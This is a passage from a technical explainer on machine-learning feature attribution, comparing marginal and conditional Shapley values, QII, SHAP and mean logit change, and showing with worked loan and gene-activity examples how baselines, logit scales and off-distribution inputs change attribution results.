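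The simulations used normally distributed features with random correlations. One set had three features, one with a coefficient of 0, and another had ten, three with a coefficient of 0. Each run used randomly drawn values for the remaining coefficients and a randomly drawn case to explain, and there were 1,000 runs with three features. Marginal scores came closer to the chosen standard, and the most precise ones belonged mainly to the features with a coefficient of 0. This is expected, because swapping the value of a feature that doesn't affect the model's output changes nothing, however few rows are sampled.

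The test on real data used the Human Activity Recognition data set, which contains 10,299 recordings from smartphones with 561 features each. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. They needed to be able to read the model's coefficients, but it didn't have to predict well. The features are related partly because they share a cause, the activity the person was performing. The researchers calculated marginal scores with the SHAP package and conditional scores with *shapr*, and again concluded that the marginal scores were better.

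This result follows from the choice of standard. For a linear model, the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal scores could differ from the standard only through sampling error, while the conditional scores would differ from it even with unlimited data. The experiments by Aas and colleagues have the same weakness, except that their standard favors the conditional scores. The terms in the formula and the conditional scores both add up to the right total, so that property doesn't favor either one.

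The gap measured in the smartphone test combines the difference between the two definitions with any error in the conditional expectations, which the researchers had to estimate from nearby cases.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Janzing and colleagues say that all their ideas were at least implicit in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company that uses a classifier to choose whom to hire. The classifier's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with being hired. It matters which of them the classifier uses, because the company could defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

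Suppose the classifier approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number of approvals does not change. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, the number rises by 20%. These two results show that the classifier was using lifting ability, not gender.

Quantitative Input Influence, or QII, turns this procedure into a definition. One first chooses a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women approved. The influence of input i is

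$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

where X₋ᵢUᵢ is the original input with entry i replaced by an independent draw from that feature's own distribution. Q can also be the output for a single case. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) uses QII in this way to measure how much facts about a movie influence the rating that a system predicts for a particular user. For the model f = x1 and the case (1, 1), the influence of x1 is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the influence of x2 is 0.

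Replacing one input at a time can miss influence that only appears in combination. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either input alone doesn't affect the decision, but changing both does. In a data set on incomes, they found that no single input had any influence on the classification for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

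They therefore define the influence of a set of inputs in the same way, by replacing the whole set, and use the Shapley value to divide the credit among the inputs. If half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent, then redrawing both entries changes the young person's result with probability 1/4. The Shapley value then gives age and income 1/8 each.

QII randomizes the inputs in S, whereas the marginal value function keeps the inputs in S and randomizes the rest. Both give the same Shapley values for the output of a single case. Feature i adds the same amount to QII when the features in S are already random as it adds to the marginal expectation when all features other than i and those in S are already fixed. Each order of features in one calculation therefore matches the reverse order in the other, and the average over all orders is the same.

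Kumar and colleagues describe QII as drawing each replaced feature separately, but Datta and colleagues' definition for a set of inputs draws the replaced features together from their joint distribution, independently of the inputs that stay. This can change the result. Let f = x1·x2·x3, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x2 always equals x3. If we set x1 to 1, the average output is 1/2 when we copy x2 and x3 from the same row, but 1/4 when we draw them separately. The effect of the intervention is 1/2, because setting x1 does not break the link between x2 and x3.

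Because the analyst can choose Q, the interventional reading can also address the problem of proxies. Let Q be the difference between the average logits of two groups. In the loan model, applicants with high and low incomes have average logits of 0.8 and −0.8, a difference of 1.6. If we randomize the income entry but still group applicants by their real income, the difference remains 1.6, so the entry has no influence on it. If we randomize the postcode entry, both averages become 0, so postcode has an influence of 1.6. The observational reading can show that income is associated with the score, and QII can also show which entry produces the association, provided the analyst thinks to compare the income groups.

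### SHAP's definition and its algorithm

The dispute owes much of its heat to SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the framework that made Shapley values popular for explaining models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six earlier methods had a common form, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then proved that Shapley values are the only numbers of this form with three properties:

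- the numbers add up to the model's output
- a missing feature gets zero
- a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

The proof leaves open what the model's output is when a feature is missing. Since most models cannot process an input with gaps, Lundberg and Lee defined that output as the conditional expectation. They then simplified it in two steps:

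$$E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}])$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, and the second also assumes that the model is linear. KernelSHAP takes the first step, so it returns marginal values.

If the features are correlated, sampling more rows does not close the gap between the estimate and the conditional value, because the estimate approaches the marginal value.

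Aas and colleagues treated the gap between the definition and the algorithm as an error in the algorithm and tried to correct it. Janzing and colleagues consider the algorithm right and the definition wrong, and call such corrections flawed.

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP follows the splits in each decision tree. When a split uses a missing feature, it averages the branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that took it. Kumar and colleagues class this version as a conditional method but note that it gives no credit to a feature absent from the trees, since the trees hold no information about that feature's distribution. For a tree that splits only on x1, it would give x1 a credit of 1/2 and x2 a credit of 0, the same as the marginal version. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) attributes the marginal version to TreeSHAP,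 and Sarpong and Commey list both versions as available modes.

The names are no more consistent than the software.

| Value function | Name | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | observational conditional expectation | Chen and colleagues |
| Conditional expectation | conditional value | Sarpong and Commey |
| Conditional expectation | SHAP values | Lundberg and Lee, in their definition |
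| Conditional expectation | on-manifold value function | *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* |
| Marginal expectation | interventional conditional expectation | Chen and colleagues |
| Marginal expectation | unconditional expectation | Janzing and colleagues |
| Marginal expectation | marginal or interventional value | Sarpong and Commey |
| Marginal expectation | interventional SHAP | *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* |
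| Output with missing features set to one fixed baseline | single-reference value | Sarpong and Commey |
| Output with missing features set to one fixed baseline | Baseline Shapley | Sundararajan and Najmi |

The word "conditional" is ambiguous because it appears in names for both expectations. "Marginal" is ambiguous too, because game theorists call v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) the marginal contribution of player i whichever expectation defines v. A study can avoid this confusion by stating how it filled in the missing features.

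### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues accept that interventional scores describe what a model does with its inputs, but they deny that these scores are right for every purpose. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and observational scores "true to the data". A rejected loan applicant needs scores that are true to the model, and the interventional scores did better in a test on predictions of loan default. They think most uses of explainable AI also need scores that are true to the model. The cancer biologist is their exception, because she is interested in the biology, which many different models could represent about equally well.

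To see which scores would be more useful to her, they used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the drug response because, with real responses, they would not have known which genes were the true causes. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise. Then they trained a linear model on all 1,000 genes, ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, and counted how many of the 40 causal genes appeared by each position in the ranking.

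The linear model was a Lasso, which minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly 0. Both kinds of score found the causal genes more often than a random ranking did, but the observational scores found more of them than the interventional scores did.

They then repeated the experiment using only interventional scores and an Elastic Net, which also penalizes the squares of the coefficients. The Elastic Net's scores recovered more causal genes than the Lasso's interventional scores, and about as many as the Lasso's observational scores.

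Two genes that always have the same activity show why. Suppose the best prediction needs a total coefficient of 2. The Lasso's penalty is 2 for the coefficients (2, 0) and also for (1, 1), so it has no reason to share the weight. The sum of the squares is 4 for (2, 0) but only 2 for (1, 1), so the Elastic Net does share it. For a patient whose activity in both genes is one unit above average, the credits are:

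| Model | Reading | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·A, a possible Lasso | interventional | 2 | 0 |
| 2·A, a possible Lasso | observational | 1 | 1 |
| A + B, the Elastic Net | interventional | 1 | 1 |
| A + B, the Elastic Net | observational | 1 | 1 |

If gene B is the real cause and the Lasso happened to keep gene A, the interventional scores put B at the bottom of the list. The scores describe the Lasso correctly, but its selection of A over B was arbitrary. One can compensate afterwards by using observational scores, which spread credit across both genes, or avoid the problem by training a model that spreads it, such as the Elastic Net. Chen and colleagues prefer to change the model. Estimating the matrices for the observational scores took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

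The experiment therefore supports the view that the purpose matters, but it is weaker evidence for the observational reading than the first comparison suggests, because much of the interventional scores' disadvantage came from the Lasso. Observational scores also do not identify causes. Genes A and B receive equal credit even if only one affects the response, so the biologist would still have to test both in the laboratory. In addition, the simulated response was a plain sum, which suits linear models, whereas a real drug response might depend on combinations of genes.

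The biologist can change the model because she has no interest in any particular one. A rejected applicant can't use the same remedy, because the bank made its decision with one specific model and scores from a better replacement wouldn't explain that decision.

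## Mean logit change as a measure of causal effect

Anyone with access to the bank's model can measure how one entry on a form affected the score by running the application, changing the entry and running it again. The difference between the two logits is the effect of the change on that application. The mean logit change is the average of these differences over many applications, and it is the simplest measure of importance under the interventional reading.

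For a feature X, two settings a and b, and n inputs, the definition is

$$\Delta(a,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[f\bigl(a,\,x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr)-f\bigl(b,\,x^{(i)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where x_rest stands for everything in the input except the feature. In the loan model that ignores income, the differences of 2 for setting the postcode and 0 for setting income are mean logit changes.

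### An average treatment effect with no missing outcomes

Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) take the feature as the treatment, the model's output as the outcome, and each row of data as an individual. Each individual has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, and the average effect is the mean difference between them.

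In medicine, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. If a patient had surgery, they have to estimate the outcome without it from similar patients who did not have surgery. With a model, researchers can observe both outcomes by running the same input twice, with and without the intervention. As long as the model keeps no memory between runs and returns the same logit for the same input, each individual effect and the average over those n inputs are exact. Sampling error arises only if the inputs are a sample and the claim is about a larger population. For example, if the individual effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 400 randomly drawn inputs has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1.

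Because we can measure the exact effect on each input to a model, we can also count the inputs for which the effect was negative. An ordinary drug trial can show that a drug helps on average, but usually not what share of the patients it harmed, because researchers see each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, not both.

Khademi and Honavar estimate the effects from a record of inputs and outputs instead of rerunning the model on each input. For each feature, they weight the rows so that the feature is, ideally, independent of the other inputs, and then model the output on the weighted data. One assumption is that the record includes every common cause of the feature and the output, which is easy to satisfy if it includes every input. Another, which often fails, is that every setting of the feature occurs with all values of the other inputs. If postcode and income always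 agreed, no row would show a high income in postcode group 0, and the method could not separate their effects. Someone who can run the model can enter the missing combination, although the output may not be trustworthy.

Their method would therefore suit an outside auditor who has past applications and scores but cannot submit new applications. If the auditor can access the model, a case Khademi and Honavar also allow for, rerunning it is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

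### Four choices that define the effect

"The mean logit change for income" is well defined only once we specify which logit we measure, which two settings we compare, which inputs we average over, and what we hold constant. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies that covers many of these choices. Its items include the exact output under study, the baseline, the number of samples, and whether the published values are signed or absolute.

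The two settings matter because effects need not be proportional to the size of the change, or symmetrical. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) scaled small groups of a language model's internal features up or down and measured the logits of the texts associated with those features. In one configuration, full-strength suppression lowered the logits by 1.75 on average, while full-strength amplification raised them by only 0.45, a difference that a single number for the features' effect would have hidden.

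The set of inputs matters because a mean can come entirely from part of it. If an intervention raises the logit by 2 for half the inputs and does nothing for the rest, the mean is 1, and a researcher who only checks that the mean is positive will conclude that the intervention works. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes such a case. A feature of a language model seemed important for a task about names when researchers averaged over all the test sentences, but its activity showed that it took part in only one of the two sentence patterns.

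If the software computes one input from another, the effect of changing the first input depends on whether the computed one is held constant. Suppose a model's logit is −4 times the ratio of debt to income, and the model does not otherwise use income. An applicant owes 10,000 and earns 20,000, so the ratio is 0.5 and the logit is −2. Doubling the income entry while holding the ratio at 0.5 does not change the logit. If the software recomputes the ratio, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the logit rises by 1. Both are effects of setting income, so a report should state which one it gives.

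### Logits and probabilities

The main reason to measure the effect in logits, even though most people find probabilities easier to understand, is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. An intervention that raises the logit by 2 always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A rise from −1 to +1 moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, a change of 46 percentage points, while a rise from 3 to 5 moves it from 0.953 to 0.993, a change of 4 percentage points.

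*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of a language model under conflicting instructions, gives a more extreme example. Raising an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point, but requires its logit to rise by 9.22 if all the others stay the same. Log probability does not help near 100%, since it rises by only 0.01. The paper therefore argues for log odds.

Log probability is still a common choice for longer pieces of text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one step at a time from a language model's written reasoning and record how the log probability of each later step changes. If a removal lowered a later step's probability from 99.9999% to 99%, its log probability would hardly change.

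Logits also suit models that add up their inputs. In a logistic regression, the logit is a constant plus the sum of each feature times its coefficient, so raising one feature by one unit changes the logit by the same amount for every applicant. *REPID* (2022), a paper on plotting feature effects, shows that if a feature does not interact with the others, its effect has the same shape for every input, so the average describes them all. On the probability scale, the effect in the same regression varies between applicants, depending on how close their predicted probability already is to 0 or 1.

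An intervention with a mean logit change of Δ multiplies the odds by a geometric mean of e^Δ, so a mean change of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of the odds.

The drawback is that a large change in a logit may have no practical effect. A bank that approves applications above 50% makes the same decision at 0.953 and 0.993, although the logits differ by about 2. The mean changes in logit and probability can even have opposite signs. Suppose an intervention moves half the applicants from a logit of −1 to +1 and the other half from 8 to 5. The mean logit change is −0.5, but the mean probability rises by about 23 percentage points, because the second group's probability falls by less than one percentage point.

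*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice between measuring probabilities and logit differences affects conclusions. The researchers replaced internal activity in GPT-2 XL at different positions in a factual prompt, then used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last part of the subject's name. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 for probabilities and 1.22 for logit differences. With another, it was 1.74 and 0.77. The paper also warns that measuring probability can miss components with a negative effect. For example, a probability that is already 0.007 has little room to fall.

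*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when their results differ. This advice comes from experience rather than proof, and the share of decisions that change may well be the better measure for someone whose loan depends on a threshold.

### Many classes and the constant that cancels

With more than two possible answers, a change in one raw logit can mean nothing at all. A classifier converts its logits ℓ into probabilities by the softmax formula,

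$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^c, which cancels. An intervention could therefore raise every logit by 3 without changing any prediction.

There are several ways to remove the constant. Subtracting the logit of a rival answer gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this difference for a task in which a language model chooses between two names. The average difference was about 3.5, so the model gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the other. Subtracting the average of all the logits gives a centered logit. Another option is to calculate the log odds of one answer against all the others combined. The table shows these measures for answer A in a classifier with three answers.

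| Logits of A, B and C | Probability of A | Raw logit of A | A minus B | Centered logit of A | Log odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.24 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.13 |

Only the raw logit changes between the first two rows, and it should not. In the third row, C becomes the most likely answer, which changes the centered logit and the log odds but not the raw logit or the difference between A and B. The difference is still the right measure for comparing only A and B.

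Cho and colleagues use centered logits so that an equal shift in every logit does not count as an effect. They otherwise use the definition above, the difference between the outputs under two do-operations, but average it over the positions in a generated text instead of over inputs. The effect on the whole text is exactly the average of the effects at each position.

Centering gives every answer the same weight. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, most of them very unlikely in any given context. If an intervention lowered the logits of all the unlikely ones by 1, the centered logit of the likely answer would rise by nearly 1, but its probability would barely change. Centered logits are also on a different scale from log odds. With two classes, the centered logit is half the log odds, so a change of 1 in the centered logit is a change of 2 in the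 log odds.

### The LendingClub test

Chen and colleagues used the mean change in log odds to decide which kind of Shapley value serves a rejected applicant better. Their data came from LendingClub, a site on which people lend to one another, and included the status of each loan and facts such as the applicant's age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. The test had four steps:

1. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would default.
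2. For each applicant, they calculated an observational and an interventional Shapley value for every feature.
3. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value and, starting from the top, set up to ten of them to the population mean, one after another.
4. After each replacement, they recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default and calculated its mean and standard deviation over all applicants.

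A better explanation should make the log odds fall faster. The interventional ranking led to a far greater decrease than the observational one. The decrease varied widely among applicants. Chen and colleagues expected this because the replacements do little to lower the log odds of people who are already close to the mean or already have low odds of default.

The test depends on each applicant having followed a personal ranking. If everyone had reset the same feature, the mean change would have been 0, because the model is linear in the log odds and deviations from a population's mean add up to 0.

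However, the test does not show which reading is better, because its set-up determines the result, as it did in Janzing and colleagues' experiments. Setting feature j to its mean μj lowers the log odds by βj(xj − μj), where βj is its coefficient, and in a linear model this is the feature's interventional Shapley value. Setting features to their means in descending order of these values therefore gives the greatest possible decrease after every step, for every applicant.

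Observational scores can rank a feature the model does not use above one it does. Suppose the log odds of default are 2·x1 + 0.7·x3, and every feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model does not use x2, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x1, and x3 is independent of both. For an applicant with the values (1, 1, 1), the interventional scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 0 and 0.7, and the observational scores are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7.

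| Features reset | Interventional order | Change in log odds | Observational order | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | −2 | x1 | −2 |
| 2 | x1, x3 | −2.7 | x1, x2 | −2 |
| 3 | x1, x3, x2 | −2.7 | x1, x2, x3 | −2.7 |

The applicant who follows the observational ranking wastes the second step on an entry that the model never reads.

Chen and colleagues come close to saying that the result was inevitable. They explain that in a linear model the interventional approach first changes the feature with the largest absolute value of βj(xj − μj), which produces the greatest change in the output. (The sign matters as well. Resetting a feature with a value of −2 would raise the log odds of default by 2.)

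One can just as easily design a test that favors the observational scores. Suppose someone guessing the log odds can learn only one of the three features. The guess moves from 0 to 2 if they learn x1, to 1.8 if they learn x2, and to 0.7 if they learn x3. The observational scores rank the features in this order, while the interventional scores rank x2 last.

So a test that intervenes cannot fairly decide which of the two readings is the correct meaning of importance. It can show how much an applicant would lose by relying on the wrong one. The applicant is asking about changing entries, so the LendingClub test does measure what matters to them. It would have been more informative with a nonlinear model, where even the interventional ranking might do badly, because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of features while the applicant starts from one.

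Tests of this kind are common, but they do not agree well with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the attribution method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. They also describe a test by Bastings and colleagues in which the correct answer does not come from an attribution formula. The experimenters plant a known shortcut in the training texts, such as a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This test still measures what the model uses, so it would not settle which kind of score is better for predicting outputs, but its design does not mathematically guarantee that either kind will do better.

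### Effects that cancel

A mean logit change of 0 does not show that a feature has no effect. For example, a model might score loans by whether their length suits their purpose. It returns a logit of +1 for a long loan to buy a home or a short loan to buy a car, and −1 for the other two combinations. Half of the applicants want a home and half want a car.

| Purpose | Logit with a short loan | Logit with a long loan | Effect of a long loan |
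|---|---|---|---|
| Home | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Car | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Loan length determines the sign of every applicant's score, but its mean logit change is 0. The mean absolute change and the standard deviation of the individual effects are both 2.

Comparing whole distributions instead of means would not reveal the effect here. Raskutti and colleagues define a feature's causal relevance as the largest divergence between the distributions of the outcome under any two settings of the feature. By this definition, an intervention that spread the outcomes out without moving their average would count as an effect. But for this model's logit, the relevance of loan length is 0, because half of the applicants score +1 and half score −1 whether everyone gets a long loan or everyone gets a short one. We can see the effect only by comparing each applicant's logit under the two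 settings.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) showed how to plot such comparisons in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. A feature's influence was usually displayed with a partial dependence plot, a curve of the average prediction as the feature takes each of its possible values. If the curve shows logits, the mean logit change is the difference between two points on it. Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing a separate curve for each input, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the loan example, the average is a flat line, while the ICE curves form a cross.

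An engineer with hundreds of features can't inspect a plot for each, so Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, summarize each feature's ICE curves with a single number. They compute each curve's standard deviation over the feature's values, then average over all curves to get the feature's importance. An older measure takes the standard deviation of the average curve instead. In the loan example, with both lengths equally common, the older measure gives 0 and the new one gives 1. Palar and colleagues prove that, for functions of certain forms, the older measure never exceeds the new one.

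They also report how much the importance varies from curve to curve, as a sign of interactions between features. In the loan example, this figure would be 0 despite the very strong interaction, because every curve varies by the same amount and only the direction differs. The standard deviation of the signed effects would detect this interaction.

Cancellation also happens outside constructed examples. The note on population statistics reports an experiment with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to encourage some behavior. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

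Reporting the share of inputs whose logit moves in the expected direction takes little extra work beyond reporting the mean. Cho and colleagues report it for two groups of texts, comparing features taken from a representative member of each group with features taken from a random member.

| Group | Source of the features | Mean change in centered logit | Share of other texts with a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
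| First | representative text | +0.598 | 100% |
| First | random text | +0.068 | 70% |
| Second | representative text | +0.239 | 100% |
| Second | random text | −0.011 | 40% |

The mean of −0.011 looks like no effect, but the logits of 40% of the texts rose.

Once the spread is known, the next step is to explain it. In the loan example, splitting the applicants by purpose gives two groups with uniform effects of +2 and −2, and REPID looks for regions of this kind. *RHALE* (2023), another paper on effect plots, also warns that the average alone may mislead, and measures how far the local effects depart from it. A split found only after trying many deserves some suspicion. One commenter in the discussion below the note on population statistics recommends reporting the variance next to the mean, but cautions that removing data until the variance is small would start to resemble p-hacking, the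 practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

### Two features that are each sufficient

Spread and absolute change don't help if every individual effect is 0. Suppose a bank's identity-checking model has the logit 4·max(X1, X2), where X1 is 1 if the applicant has supplied a passport and X2 is 1 if they have supplied a driving license. Either document is enough, and one applicant has supplied both.

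| Passport X1 | License X2 | Logit | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Removing either document alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the logit by 4. An analyst who tests one feature at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. The same problem occurs in the opposite direction in Datta and colleagues' classifier for age and income, where a young person with a low income gained nothing from changing only one input.

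Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by a simple counterfactual test neither one caused it to break. Mueller argues that methods that intervene on one part of a neural network at a time will systematically miss such causes, and that the problem is worse in networks that compensate for damage. He adds that effects inside networks usually add up, so that each part makes some measurable difference, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. It can still arise from a model's inputs, since documents often state the same fact twice.

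One remedy, which Mueller recommends, is to activate a cause where it is absent as well as remove it where it is present. For an applicant with no documents, adding either a passport or a license raises the logit by 4. Including applicants without a license in the inputs can also reveal the passport's effect. If passports and licenses are independent and half of all applicants have each, a passport raises the logit by 4 for the half without a license and by 0 for the rest, so the mean logit change is 2. Among applicants who all have a license, the mean change is 0.

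The other remedy is to change several features together. The Shapley value does this automatically. With no documents as the baseline, whichever document comes first in an order adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 2 on average. The difficulty is that there are many combinations to test. Thirty features have 435 pairs and far more sets of three or more. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds causes one at a time instead of trying every set.

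Wei and colleagues keep the number of runs proportional to the number of text segments. Their basic method removes each segment once and fits a linear model to the results, using each segment's coefficient as its importance. An extended version adds an equal number of runs that each remove a random pair. For the two documents, a linear fit to the single removals sets both coefficients to 0, and including the joint removal raises both to 2. But a text with 51 segments has 1,275 pairs, so 51 random pairs would include a particular redundant pair 4% of the time. The extra runs are therefore more likely to detect redundancy if the analyst chooses pairs that seem redundant, such as two sentences that give the same figure.

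When an analyst changes several features together, the measured effect is that of the set, not of any single feature in it. Cho and colleagues steer five or ten features at once and accordingly describe their results as effects of feature sets.

### Zero, mean and sampled replacements

To measure what a feature's actual value contributes, one has to replace it with another value. Mueller lists three common choices for the internal parts of a network: zero, the mean, and a value from another input. The same choices exist for inputs. Which one is used can change the size of the result and even its sign.

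Suppose a third of all applicants have two bank accounts, a third have four and a third have six. The model adds (k − 4)²/4 to the logit of default for an applicant with k accounts, so having very few or very many accounts raises the predicted risk. For an applicant with six, it adds 1. The effect of that value is 1 minus the amount the model adds after the value is replaced.

| Replacement | Amount added after replacement | Effect for an applicant with six accounts | Mean effect over all applicants |
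|---|---|---|---|
| Zero accounts | 4 | −3 | −3.33 |
| The mean, four accounts | 0 | +1 | +0.67 |
| A random applicant's number | 0.67 on average | +0.33 | 0 |

Having six accounts helps the applicant compared with having none, but hurts compared with having four. All three effects are correct, but the one in the last column can mislead when averaged over the whole population. If a feature is independent of the other inputs, replacing everyone's value with a random one doesn't change the distribution of inputs, so the mean effect is 0 however much the model relies on the feature. Measuring that reliance then requires the absolute changes, or a comparison of two fixed settings such as two accounts and four.

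Disagreement of this kind also occurs with real models. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean could reverse the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey reason that different baselines correspond to different questions, so they count this dependence as a failure only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

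That seems right, but the researcher still has to decide which question to ask. Zero is a natural replacement value when it means that something is absent, such as a missing document, but Mueller considers it generally unprincipled for parts of a network whose default value is not zero. For images, where zero means a black pixel, Sarpong and Commey call it almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image. Wei and colleagues delete the text altogether. An applicant considering closing two of six accounts needs only the logits for six accounts and for four, not any of these defaults. The mean happens to be four in this example, but the model will also return a logit for a mean that no application contains, such as 0.5 for a postcode group that is always 0 or 1.

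## Inputs the model would never meet

Setting one feature alone can produce an impossible combination of ordinary values whenever the features depend on one another. Such an input is harder to notice than a single impossible value, such as a postcode group of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features. X1 and X2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and X3 is always their product. A case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2 must have X3 = 2. If an analyst sets X3 to 5 and leaves X1 and X2 unchanged, the model receives (1, 2, 5), which no real case could match.

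Marginal expectations require many inputs of this kind. To find the value of X1 and X2 together, the analyst keeps the 1 and the 2 and copies X3 from other rows, where it almost never equals 2. The effect on the scores can be large. Take the family of models

$$f_c = x_3 + c\,(x_3 - x_1 x_2)$$

where c is any number. For every real case the bracket is 0 and the output is x3, so these models all fit the training data equally well. Their marginal Shapley values for the case (1, 2, 2) are nevertheless very different.

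| c | Output | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Credit of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −5 | −5 | 12 |

Each row is correct for its own model. Someone who raises the out-of-distribution objection can accept that, because the model does return those outputs when an analyst enters those values. They object that the effect may depend on behavior that training never constrained, here the value of c, which has nothing to do with why a real case got a 2. Because training leaves such behavior unconstrained, an explanation can also hide a feature that the model relies on.

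Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two readings a catch-22, since conditional expectations require a further model of how the features are related and marginal expectations require outputs for unrealistic inputs. Their conclusion that intervening on some of a case's features is "inherently misleading" goes too far. In the loan model that ignores income, every combination of postcode and income occurs in the data, so overwriting the income entry never produces a kind of input that was missing from training.

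### Shuffling a column

The objection also applies to permutation importance, one of the oldest and most popular measures. The analyst shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's predictions worsen. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that this can be highly misleading when a flexible model is trained on correlated features. For example, if a model uses sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests it on pregnant men.

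One simulation used ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, so they should have tied in importance. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still gave the right order. More data reduced the bias, but with strong correlations even 5,000 cases did not remove it.

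Suppose the outcome equals x1, and every training case (x1, x2) is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). A decision tree can predict these cases perfectly with one split on either feature. If half the trees in a forest split on x1 and half on x2, the forest returns (x1 + x2)/2. It is right for every training case, but for (1, 0) it returns 0.5 instead of 1. Shuffling x2 therefore harms the predictions as much as shuffling x1, although x2 has no effect on the outcome.

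Hooker and Mentch found a similar pattern with correlated features that were not identical. Their forests' predictions followed x1 where there were data and moved toward a mixture of x1 and x2 elsewhere. When they instead trained 100 neural networks on such data, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more in the empty regions than near the data.

Judged against the process that generated the data, as Hooker and Mentch judge it, the forest's score for x2 is clearly wrong. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the score is still true to the model, because the forest's output does change when x2 changes. The linear models also had an advantage, because the true relationship was linear and they could extrapolate it correctly.

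Three recommended alternatives stay close to real cases: drawing the feature's replacement values from its distribution given the other features, training a new model without the feature, and shuffling the feature before training a new model. These methods ranked the features the same way in simulations, but they all give correlated features lower importance. For a linear model and two normal features with correlation r, the importance of each is 1 − r² times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.9, each feature has 19% of its uncorrelated importance, and as r approaches 1, the importance of both approaches 0, however much the outcome depends on them together.

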